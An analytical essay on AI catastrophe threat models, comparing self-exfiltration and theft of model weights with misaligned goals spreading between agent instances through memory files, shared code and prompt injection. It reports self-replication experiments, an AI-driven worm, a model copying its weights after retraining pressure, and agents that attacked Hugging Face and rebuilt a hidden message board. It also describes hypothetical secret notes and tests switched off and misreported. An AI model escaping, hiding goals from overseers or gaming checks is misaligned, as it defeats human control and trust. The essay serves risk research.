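# Threat models in which instructions, not model weights, are what spreads

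## What can spread: model weights or the text that models read

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and on the text it receives as input. In many scenarios of AI catastrophe, a thief copies the weights or the model copies them itself. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, so the copy would be outside the developer's control. In other scenarios, a harmful behaviour or goal passes from one running copy of a model to another through prompts, notes, shared documents and messages. The weights stay where they are, so guarding them does not stop the spread.

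### A coding agent and its files

A developer trains a model once and then runs it many times. Each running copy is called an instance and works on its own input. Thousands of instances can share one set of weights. An instance's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next output. When a session ends, the next instance starts from the same weights with a fresh context.

The AI company Anthropic, for example, describes its programming tool Claude Code as a harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness gives the model its tools (actions such as reading a file or running a command), checks permissions, loads files, and runs the loop that chains one action to the next. An agent is a model instance that acts over many steps with such tools.

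When a programmer opens Claude Code on a project, the harness first sends the system prompt, which contains standing instructions on using tools, behaving safely and formatting answers. It adds a project file, named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where the team has recorded information such as build commands and naming conventions. It then loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever limit it reaches first, of MEMORY.md, a memory file that Claude wrote in earlier sessions. The programmer's request goes into the same context.

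A team shares the project file through version control, so everyone who works on the project gets it. The memory file stays on one machine, where each note remains until the user or Claude edits or deletes it. Anthropic describes both files as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model may not follow them. A user who wants to be certain that an action is blocked has to write a hook, a handler that the harness runs regardless of what the model does.

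Some harnesses give agents more ways to instruct themselves. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents running in OpenClaw (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026), an open-source harness that puts several text files into the context on every turn. Those files hold the agent's persona and operating instructions, and the agent can rewrite them. By default, OpenClaw also starts a turn every thirty minutes without a human message and tells the model to follow a checklist in another file. In principle, an agent could leave itself instructions and carry them out unprompted. The agents in the study rarely did this and mostly waited for people to direct them.

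An instance that remembers nothing after its session can still pass a behaviour on through text, without any change to the model's weights. For example, an agent might fail to get a test to pass on Monday, switch the test off, and write in its notes that the test is unreliable and should stay off. On Tuesday the harness starts a new instance and loads the note. The new instance has no record of Monday's failure, and its notes usually contain good advice, so it leaves the test off. If the programmer then asks it to record what it knows in the shared project file, a colleague's agent reads the same advice on Wednesday.

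Redwood Research's essay *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* concedes that current models are "in some sense stateless", since they see only their current input, but argues that changing that input may be enough to change a model's behavior across many tasks.

In context-borne spread, a behaviour or goal passes between instances through text they read, with no change to the weights. The text that spreads is called the payload, and each transfer to a new agent is a hop. A hop fails if no instance writes the text down, if nothing delivers it to another context, or if the reader ignores it. The channel can be a message or a file, and the experiments in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) use both. The file doesn't have to be a designated memory. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* also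 counts a shared codebase or a company's Slack workspace as long-term memory, because agents write there during one task and read there during another.

### The two pure cases

| | Copied weights | Context-borne spread |
|---|---|---|
| What must be copied | The full set of weights, plus a harness and a prompt to set the copy to work | The payload, which can be a few lines |
| What must run it | Software that serves the model, on hardware with enough memory to hold it | Any instance that is already running and reads the text |
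| Who controls the host | Whoever has taken or rented the machine, possibly the copy itself | The same companies and users as before |

Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. The copying itself has been demonstrated with open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which such models broke into other machines and set up working copies there. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, has about 27 billion weights, which take up some 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is roughly two million times the 25 kilobytes that Claude Code will load from a memory file. The model ran on a single A100, a data-centre graphics chip. This is modest hardware of its kind, but whoever runs a copy must still own, rent or break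 into it. A text payload needs no hardware of its own, because it runs on whatever is already running the model that reads it.

A copy of a model's weights has every ability and disposition of the original, including those nobody has discovered. A text payload carries only what its words convey, and the model reading it may not comply. But a payload isn't tied to one model. Coding agents from different companies read AGENTS.md, so a payload in that file could reach models that have no weights in common.

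Who controls the host affects how anyone can respond after the spread. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who configures it and can revoke its permissions, from the provider, which supplies the model. Once weights are running on a stranger's machine, the provider can no longer withdraw the model and the original owner's permissions have no effect. When instructions spread through context instead, both keep all their powers, so the owner can delete the file and the provider can refuse the request if one of them notices.

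### Cases in between

Real scenarios often mix the two. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists six pathways to serious harm. One is self-exfiltration. Another is a persistent rogue internal deployment, in which instances run inside the developer's systems without authorisation or monitoring. The weights stay on the developer's hardware, but the developer has lost control of some of what runs there. Redwood Research is concerned that those instances could then covertly alter memory files, system prompts or the requests that other instances receive, all of which would be context-borne spread. They could also tamper with the servers that run the model, for example by adding steering vectors, which are numbers that shift a model's internal activity as it works. Steering vectors would change other instances' behaviour without altering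 the weights or the text.

Text can also end up in weights. If a developer trains its next model on documents or code that contain a payload, the developer itself makes the copy, and deleting the documents afterwards does not remove what the model has learned. Anthropic lists poisoning the training data of future models as a separate pathway. Redwood Research considers a faster version, in which a developer retrains a deployed model every few days on recent code and conversations so that it can recall them. Retraining driven by human ratings of a model's outputs would spread a payload poorly, because humans decide what to reinforce and the model has no intended way to leave messages for its successors.

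Contaminated training text may contain nothing a reader would recognise as an instruction. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes work by Owain Evans on subliminal learning, in which a model taught to prefer owls generated number sequences that looked meaningless. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the researchers had filtered out references associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models descended from the same base model. Spreading a preference this way therefore relies on similar weights, which a note in plain English does not need.

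Malware that brings a model along is another mixed case. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, that runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over and uses them to plan a separate attack on each new target. The worm depends on copied weights, but nobody has to steal them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. In fifteen week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, and its longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers had not optimised the worm for stealth, so the figures don't show how it would fare against a defended company. The design matters more than the figures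 because infected machines with suitable graphics chips can run the model for those without them, so the weights don't have to go everywhere the worm goes. Since the model runs on infected machines, no AI provider can cut the worm off.

The self-replication experiment by Air and colleagues also partly belongs here. Closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's on the new machine. The copy therefore shared its parent's harness and prompt but not its weights.

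### Who wrote the text

An attacker can start the spread of text with prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads, such as a file or a web page, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An ordinary injection redirects the agent that reads it. If the injection also includes an instruction to copy the text to where other agents will read it, it behaves like a worm, and some people treat it as malware.

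A model might also write such text on purpose. Redwood Research imagines an AI that, in some contexts, objects to how its lab handles AI welfare. This usually has little effect, but occasionally the AI leaves a prominent note in a memory store that humans cannot read, to make later instances care more about the issue. It keeps the note secret because it expects the lab to object to the cost. As such notes accumulate, the concern could grow into a long-term aim strong enough to motivate sabotage. When Redwood Research published the essay, it called this threat speculative and knew of no clear example. "On purpose" need not imply an inner life here and can be read as shorthand for observable behaviour, which is how Shapira and colleagues use such words.

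Text can also spread without any person or model intending it, as with the note about the switched-off test. A model may continue a pattern it finds in its context, so later instances can pick up a bad habit from a shared codebase. Such a case has no hostile author, and there may be no single sentence that looks wrong.

Whether a developer's risk assessment covers a text depends partly on where the text came from. The threat model in Anthropic's April update includes harmful side effects of misaligned actions, intended or not, but excludes intentional misuse and "honest mistakes". An attacker's payload is therefore largely left to other assessments. The switched-off test is covered only if switching it off was misaligned, which depends on the definition of misalignment.

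### Misalignment, pervasive and context-dependent

Loosely, a model is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic uses a tighter definition in its August 2026 risk report, a published argument about how much risk its models pose and why. The report defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it influences the output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act). It counts as misaligned even when nobody can observe it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this definition and mostly likes it in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

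Because the definition refers to a context, the same weights can perform an acceptable computation after reading one file and a misaligned one after reading another. The definition also excludes carelessness. Mowshowitz relays a point from the researcher Nate Soares that a model that is careless about starting subagents (further instances that take on part of its task) can bring about a misaligned state without having been misaligned itself. Much unintended spread might happen this way.

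The August report also distinguishes pervasive from context-dependent misalignment. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or evaluation should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough that testing could plausibly miss it.

Anthropic worried less about context-dependent misalignment in its April update. It saw no reason to expect such misalignment to be strategic, covert or consistent across contexts. The main danger it saw was that the conditions that trigger a rare bad action might also happen to offer a good opportunity for serious harm, which it judged rare but possible. Mowshowitz replies that the trigger might be the opportunity itself, such as the model's confidence that it is not in a test, or a position with a lot to gain. If so, serious harm would not require a coincidence,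 and the rarity of the behaviour in testing would be little reassurance.

Context-borne spread weakens the reassurance in another way. Suppose an unintended goal arises in one instance out of ten thousand. If every instance starts afresh, the goal stays about that rare, but if the one instance can write to a file that the others read, the goal may become more common. Redwood Research uses the term "deployment-time spread of misalignment" for unintended goals that spread after release, through shared text or through updates to the model during use. It considers this the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developer, though still quite unlikely with the models it was writing about. A model that was misaligned from the start would have to hide it through most of its training and testing. With deployment-time spread, even good testing before release could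 find almost nothing, because the goal would still be very rare.

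## The view that copied weights are the main danger

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can monitor its use, refuse requests, ban accounts, fix weaknesses and switch the model off. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model without these controls. This is the main reason for treating copied weights as the biggest danger, whether the worry is that a thief will copy them or that the model will.

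### What a developer loses

Open-weight models provide the best evidence here, because anyone who downloads one is in much the same position as someone who has stolen a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. It notes that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model, and that users can disable any separate monitoring model. If someone finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards), the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host.

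Running a model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) makes this argument, comparing reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with an estimated running cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). At that price, $1,000 would buy a thief at least 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words. Besides the weights and computing power, the thief would need only the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which they might be able to infer from the weights.

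In principle, a model could reproduce without the weights file by writing a program that trains its successor. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores this with toy models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. Each has to write its offspring's architecture, the code that trains it and the text it learns from. Doing the same for a model like GPT-4 would mean paying for the training again, so a thief would much rather have the weights file.

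Once a copy of a model's weights has leaked, nobody can recall it. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

### Theft and RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to get at the weights. For each, RAND estimated which kinds of attacker could carry it out, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

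*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes three of the levels. A developer at SL1 can keep out amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is meant to stop a state that has made the developer a priority target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, begins to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres. Even SL5 is not a guarantee, since the standard defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public.

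RAND concentrated on weights partly because of the danger and partly because weights are easier to protect than the alternatives. Terabytes of weights are hard to move unnoticed, and most people who use a model don't need to read them. An engineer can memorize the architecture, however, and much training data comes from public sources. RAND considered tampering with models and the misuse of legitimate access important but left both outside the report's scope. The report makes a strong case for protecting weights, but it doesn't compare theft with the harm a model might do while its weights stay where they are.

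RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applied the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It found 44 attack vectors and proposed five levels of security for these insights too. Such insights resemble a text payload more than a weights file, because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

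### Slowing down an upload

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview lists ten security controls, several of which restrict access to the weights. A second employee has to approve requests for access, and only Anthropic-managed devices can log in to the systems that hold the weights. Employees use hardware keys that don't work on fake login pages, and their devices run only software that the company has approved. Anyone with privileged cloud access has to log in again every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, so stolen credentials should be useless on an attacker's own machines.

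The rest aim to contain or detect a break-in. Anthropic separates its networks so that an intruder in a less sensitive system can't easily move to a more sensitive one. It blocks the storage of weights outside its security perimeter and uses automated tools to search its combined logs for anomalies. It also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments.

This cap works because weights are so large. Anthropic describes them only as "multi-terabyte" and doesn't publish the limit, but suppose that the file is 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes a second:

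2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours

The cap slows the theft to 56 hours, which may not give the company enough time to notice. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, so a typical company would notice about a week after the upload finished. A thief could also halve the upload time to 28 hours by storing each weight with half as many bits, with some loss of quality. The thief could instead upload more slowly to avoid attention, but at 1 megabyte a second the upload would take 23 days.

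Smaller files get much less protection. The 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.6-27B would take 90 minutes to pass through the same connection, and a 25-kilobyte memory file would take a few thousandths of a second.

Anthropic designed these controls to protect against criminals, activists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It says they don't cover states with novel attack methods or insiders with access to the systems that process weights, which puts the company well short of SL5. Anthropic also occasionally gives its own model, Mythos Preview, fairly sensitive internal access, and acknowledges that this increases the risk of exposing sensitive data.

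### Rogue replication

A model that copies itself has to find for itself the hardware, money and plan that a human thief could supply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described this danger in 2024 as the rogue replication threat model. Air and colleagues summarise it as a threat from autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

An agent that spreads by copying its weights first has to get them out, then find computing power and a way to pay for it. Air and colleagues put the rent for a single A100 chip at $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy of Qwen3.6-27B would have to earn or steal roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year to keep running. A larger model would be much harder to keep running, since two terabytes of weights would fill 25 of these 80-gigabyte chips before the model did any work.

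The agent also has to persist, which means keeping its access to those machines when their owners or the police want to remove it. Finally, it has to multiply, with each new copy able to repeat the process. Multiplying makes persistence easier. If the copies formed many separate groups with different hosts and security habits, investigators who found one group might learn little about the others.

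The UK AI Security Institute built the RepliBench benchmark to measure the skills involved. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies on new machines and keep access to those machines.

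The institute still thought that these models were unlikely to replicate in the real world. RepliBench uses simplified tasks and scores them separately, whereas an escaping model would have to complete them all in sequence without being caught. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would pass all four only about 13% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, similarly judged that loss of control would require combining skills over long periods, which the systems of the time could not do.

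### The 2026 self-copying tests

In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported tests that covered most of the sequence in a single run. They prompted an agent to break into a server and install a working model there. The server ran a web application with one planted flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, get login details, transfer the weights and harness to the server, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The closed models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which take up about 119 gigabytes.

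| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
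| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues emphasise the rates that exclude refusals, which are the better measure of ability. The refusals offer little protection, since someone could get around them by presenting the task as a security exercise or, with an open-weight model, by training it not to refuse. The improvement between models is large whether or not refusals are counted, and all of these models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026.

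Breaking into the server was often easier than installing a working copy on it. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, but it left a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6 was much better at installing one.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It broke into the second machine and installed itself there, and the new copy went on to the third and then the fourth. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. If each hop had the 33% success rate in the table, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts, so the test shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable.

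The targets were easy because none had a web application firewall or intrusion detection, and each stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt also named the target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, are vulnerable and have suitable chips.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an evidence review from October 2026, still rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It considers only two studies, both from 2025. It treats the RepliBench paper as evidence against the capability and a study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for it. According to Air and colleagues, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model in the Pan study copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target. Because the review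 leaves out newer tests, its rating is out of date on whether a model can break in and copy itself in one run. But the review also points out that neither study shows replication continuing without human help while the model acquires resources and avoids detection. The newer tests don't show this either, because nobody was trying to stop the agents and the researchers paid for the machines.

There is less evidence that a model would try any of this on its own initiative. Air and colleagues' agents copied themselves because a prompt told them to, and the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Attempts do occur in unusual conditions. Air and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after being trained on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with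 0.5% without that training. For now, a person who deliberately launches a self-copying agent seems a more likely source of trouble than a model that tries to escape unprompted.

### A worm that steals its computing power

The adaptive worm built by Guan and colleagues shows what such a person might launch. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by patching the flaws those attacks used. This worm makes a new plan for each attack, using a 2025 model that fits on a single chip. Because the model runs on captured machines, each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

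Only 44% of the worm's attempts to gain administrator access succeeded, and most failures came from mistakes in the code it wrote. But when one copy failed, others could try again, and by the end of a week the worm had gained administrator access to an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines. Low success rates in tests of self-copying are therefore not very reassuring, because a growing population of copies gets many attempts.

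Patching also becomes harder to rely on. Guan and colleagues set up three machines with flaws that became public only after the model was trained. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts when its harness supplied published information about these flaws.

In the main experiment, however, a shared pool of chips ran the model for every copy of the worm, so the worm didn't have to set up the model on captured machines. That step matters most for the claim that the worm can sustain itself. Guan and colleagues tested it separately on machines with their own chips, and the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

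The conditions also favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could be reached from every other, and none ran antivirus software. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, which would give an alert defender some time. Because it wasn't built for stealth, it left obvious traces, such as using the same stolen credentials on many machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that defenders can still block the worm's paths by dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, revoking credentials and patching.

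### Capable weights are already public

The worm supports the view that copied weights are dangerous, but better protection of weights at AI companies would have made no difference, because Guan and colleagues used a model that anyone can download. RAND accepts that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. Some of the agents in Air and colleagues' tests downloaded the same weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying 119 gigabytes from the first machine.

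A thief who steals a closed model gains its lead over public models. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute used outside data to estimate this lead at four to eight months. It argues that strong safeguards on the best models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but most attackers can't yet use it cheaply. Stealing the best model would let an attacker avoid this delay.

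How much the lead matters depends on the task. In the self-copying tests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time when it didn't refuse, compared with 33% for the best open-weight model. But that open-weight model did as well as GPT-5.4, a closed model that was only a couple of months old. The case for guarding weights is therefore strongest for models that can do something dangerous that open-weight models can't, and it weakens as open-weight models catch up. Guarding weights can't prevent attacks that need only an ordinary capable model, because the weights of such models are already public.

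The availability of public weights does less to address the worry about rogue replication. A model that escapes to pursue an unintended goal carries that goal in its weights. If it instead installs a downloaded model, as the closed models did in the tests, it can pass on the goal only through the new model's prompt, which the new model may not follow.

### How much could an escaped copy do?

Anthropic doubts that self-exfiltration by Mythos Preview would be very harmful, and it takes more reassurance from how little an escaped copy could do than from its own ability to prevent an escape. In its April update, the company grades four reasons not to worry much about this pathway. It considers the model's likely lack of any inclination to escape and the limited stakes of an escape to be moderate mitigating factors. It rates internal monitoring as a weak factor, along with the security controls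 on the weights, even when combined with other measures to block or detect an attempt.

Anthropic argues that an outside copy would have to secure computing power and keep itself running while avoiding detection, which is probably near or beyond the limit of what Mythos Preview can do. It adds that even a copy that managed this would have less potential for major or irreversible harm than a model following most of the other pathways in the update. Anthropic also suggests that the benefit of catching a model trying to create such a copy arguably outweighs the damage if it succeeds.

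Safety policies now also place less emphasis on replication. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what models can do, once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter security. A 2024 version made it a checkpoint that did not by itself require stricter security, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that security level. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Measured ability rose quickly over the same period.

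The argument from limited stakes depends on what the model can do, so a judgement about Mythos Preview in April 2026 may not hold for a model that is better at earning money, hiding and running a long operation. The argument also barely addresses theft by people. A criminal group or a state that steals weights can provide the hardware and choose the targets, so the copy doesn't need to survive by itself. Anthropic's assessment excludes intentional misuse, but it does mention that an escaped copy could help such groups, because the weights would probably be easier to steal from the server it escaped to than from Anthropic.

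For a model acting on its own, though, the comparison with the other pathways is harder to dismiss. An escaped copy of Mythos Preview would lose access to Anthropic's systems and have to start again on whatever machine it could rent or steal. A copy that stayed could work on the company's code, its safety research and the training data of later models, while Anthropic paid for the chips. Anthropic thinks misaligned plans are unlikely to spread widely among such copies through text without somebody noticing, but the copies could try to spread them without moving any weights.

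## The view that misaligned goals will spread through shared text

A model that behaves well at release can still become dangerous over months of use if its instances keep reading what other instances have written. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, made this argument in May 2025 and has developed it in further essays. The argument doesn't assume that anyone attacks the system or that the model had a dangerous goal when training ended.

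### From one instance to many

In this argument, an unusual input in one of millions of sessions leads an instance to pursue an ambitious long-term goal that the developer didn't intend. The session will end long before the instance could achieve the goal, and more labour would help with any such goal, so the instance has a reason to get other instances to work on it too. Redwood Research calls ambitious goals "sticky" for this reason.

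The instance then needs a way to pass the goal on, such as a memory file or a shared codebase. If other instances read the text and take on the goal, each of them has the same reason to pass it on, and a once very rare disposition becomes common. This could happen gradually, as notes accumulate, or all at once, for example if an instance changed a system prompt that thousands of others receive.

Misaligned goals can spread even if few of the affected instances pass them on. In Redwood Research's AI welfare example, the spread depends on the occasional instance that leaves a note for later ones.

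The channel is the easiest part of the argument to accept, because developers have commercial reasons to build it. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) compares a model without memory to a person who can't form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn from mistakes. Herd also points out that memory could change an agent's conduct even if nothing spreads to other agents. An agent might conclude that the word "people" covers some AIs and store that conclusion. Its training to be helpful and honest towards people would then have very different consequences.

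The idea of spread predates Redwood Research's version of this view. The biologist Richard Dawkins used the word "meme" for an idea or behaviour that passes from person to person within a culture. *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) raised the possibility that AI systems would have memes too, and a commenter replied that memes need a population in which to spread. *Machines vs Memes* (2022), which Farlow, Rush and Ceruti wrote with coaching from Kokotajlo, suggested that an idea could spread among AIs because it is good at spreading, even at the expense of objectives the AIs got from their programmers or developed in training. Redwood Research's version adds that the instance has a motive for passing the goal on, since doing so serves the goal.

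### Where an ambitious goal might come from

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* begins with a familiar fault of current models, which often take unintended shortcuts to score well, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. The essay uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. These motives are fairly modest, because an instance whose goal is a high score on its current task doesn't need to control its developer, and its goal doesn't depend on how other instances score.

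The essay suggests several ways in which such an instance could become ambitious. It could happen by chance, and once might be enough. A very large task could also make an instance ambitious by giving it a mandate to have large effects on its surroundings. An instance that has covered up a fault may also need to hide the cover-up, so it has more and more to lose from discovery.

The last suggestion concerns a model that has learned to seek reward and then finds clear evidence that nobody is scoring it any more. It's unclear what goal the model would then pursue. If it reasoned about the question at length, it could settle on one that nobody had predicted.

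There is some evidence for the middle of this list. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt found a good deal of misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and according to the essay, the difficulty of the tasks probably caused much of it. But downplaying problems on a hard task is very different from pursuing a goal across many sessions. The essay describes its analysis as speculative and gives no example of a model going from the first to the second.

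### Why this might take less skill than deceiving auditors

The main alternative account of how a model could come to work against its developer is deceptive alignment, in which the model already has an unintended goal during training and hides it until after release. Such a model has to recognise tests, behave well in nearly all of them, and still act on the goal when an opportunity arises.

A model that acquires the goal only in use doesn't need to do any of this, because it doesn't yet have the goal during the audit. Suppose that one input in a million triggers the goal. An audit of 10,000 cases would have about a 1% chance of including such an input, whereas 100 million sessions would include about a hundred. The auditor's real odds could be worse, since the tests may lack whatever triggers the goal. Redwood Research suggests that an instance might consider an ambitious strategy only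 when it is clearly in the real world, with access to more computing power and more people to influence.

Memory also makes auditing harder. By the end of a long deployment, a memory store results from many instances' choices about what to write and keep, each of which affected the next. Auditors can fill a test store with invented notes, but reproducing that history is impractical, so they may never test the model in the state that eventually causes trouble.

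For these reasons, Redwood Research ranks deployment-time spread above other near-term routes to "consistent adversarial misalignment". It still thought the outcome quite unlikely, because models were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise calls deployment-time spread the most plausible of several implausible ways for AIs inside a company to cause a catastrophe directly. It describes AIs that do safety research carelessly and make the results look good as a bigger near-term danger.

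The comparison with deceptive alignment is convincing for the period before release. It is less clear afterwards, because a goal that spreads stops being rare. Once one instance in ten has it, a routine audit that uses the real memory files should find it, unless the affected instances can hide it, which takes much the same skill at deceiving auditors as deceptive alignment does. The advantage therefore depends on how developers test after release. It is large if they stop testing or test only fresh instances without the files that working instances read.

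Redwood Research expects models to gain the missing abilities soon, and it has already seen signs that they could launch persistent rogue deployments. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, wrote after OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that leading agents would probably be able to establish a covert rogue deployment within six months. She thinks the agents in such a deployment could then recruit later, more capable models and try to align them with the group's interests. Her forecast is about what agents will be able to do and doesn't estimate how often they would want to do it.

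### Many instances going wrong together

A goal can do damage even if it doesn't last. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), William Anderson argues that context-dependent misalignment is more dangerous than it looks because many instances can fail at the same time for the same reason.

Anderson describes two ways for this to happen. Agents can pick up the behaviour from each other, as in Redwood Research's argument, or something in a shared environment can affect all of them directly. For example, thousands of agents in an AI company might work in the same codebase, and a single file there could make each agent that reads it misbehave. The second way doesn't require agents to persuade each other or to pass a goal intact from one to the next.

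Suppose that 1,000 agents each go wrong on one input in 10,000. If their inputs are unrelated, one agent will occasionally misbehave, but ten will almost never do so at once. If the cause is a file they all read, nothing happens 9,999 times out of 10,000, and the other time all 1,000 go wrong together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a test that measures only the average can't distinguish them. A monitor that runs on the same model and reads the same file might fail too, which is why Anderson wants monitors from a different family of models.

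Some arguments for a model's safety rely on evidence that it has no consistent goal across contexts. Anderson thinks correlated failures would defeat these arguments, since agents in one codebase could turn on their developer together without any such goal. Anderson accepts that these agents would be less dangerous than agents that had planned to turn on their developer. Agents that go wrong because of one file have no shared plan for what to do next, and removing the file might be enough to stop them.

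### Would groups of agents become more ambitious?

Anderson also predicts that rogue swarms, groups of agents that coordinate without permission, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. This prediction loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on takeover risk from swarms of agents. Anderson gives three mechanisms for it and thinks the attack on Hugging Face provides mixed evidence for them.

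The first step is for agents to form a group. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, access and help, so it is more likely to fail alone and look for others. The OpenAI agents seem to have looked for each other mainly after getting stuck, but they only wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, a modest goal that was hard to achieve. The incident supports the claim that stuck agents recruit others. Anderson's argument also requires that, as models improve, the agents that still get stuck will mostly be the ambitious ones. That may be true, but agents will also keep running into small tasks that are impossible because of a missing password or a broken test.

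The second mechanism, drift, occurs within a swarm. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, those with more ambitious goals have more reason to seek influence, so such goals should become more common. Anderson considers this more speculative. It didn't happen in the Hugging Face case, where the agents stayed focused on the test answers.

The third is selection. Monitors and routine clean-ups break up some swarms and leave behind the ones that are best at hiding and recovering. OpenAI deleted the agents' hidden message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. A persistent goal may have survived the deletion, but it is equally possible that agents with the same weights and the same difficult task had the same idea twice. For selection to explain the board's return, something must have passed from the earlier agents to the later ones.

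Anderson also moves quickly from the claim that bad behaviour will persist to the claim that it will become more ambitious. A habit of switching off failing tests could be very persistent, because every new agent finds it convenient, without any agent's aims becoming more ambitious. If the behaviours that come back most easily are the ones that survive clean-ups, small bad habits may survive more often than grand plans.

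### Does ambition make a goal spread?

Both Redwood Research and Anderson rely on the idea that ambitious goals spread better than modest ones. This matters because a goal spreads if each case produces more than one new case on average, and dies out if the average is below one. That average is roughly the chance that an affected instance writes its goal down, multiplied by the number of instances that read the text and the chance that each reader adopts the goal.

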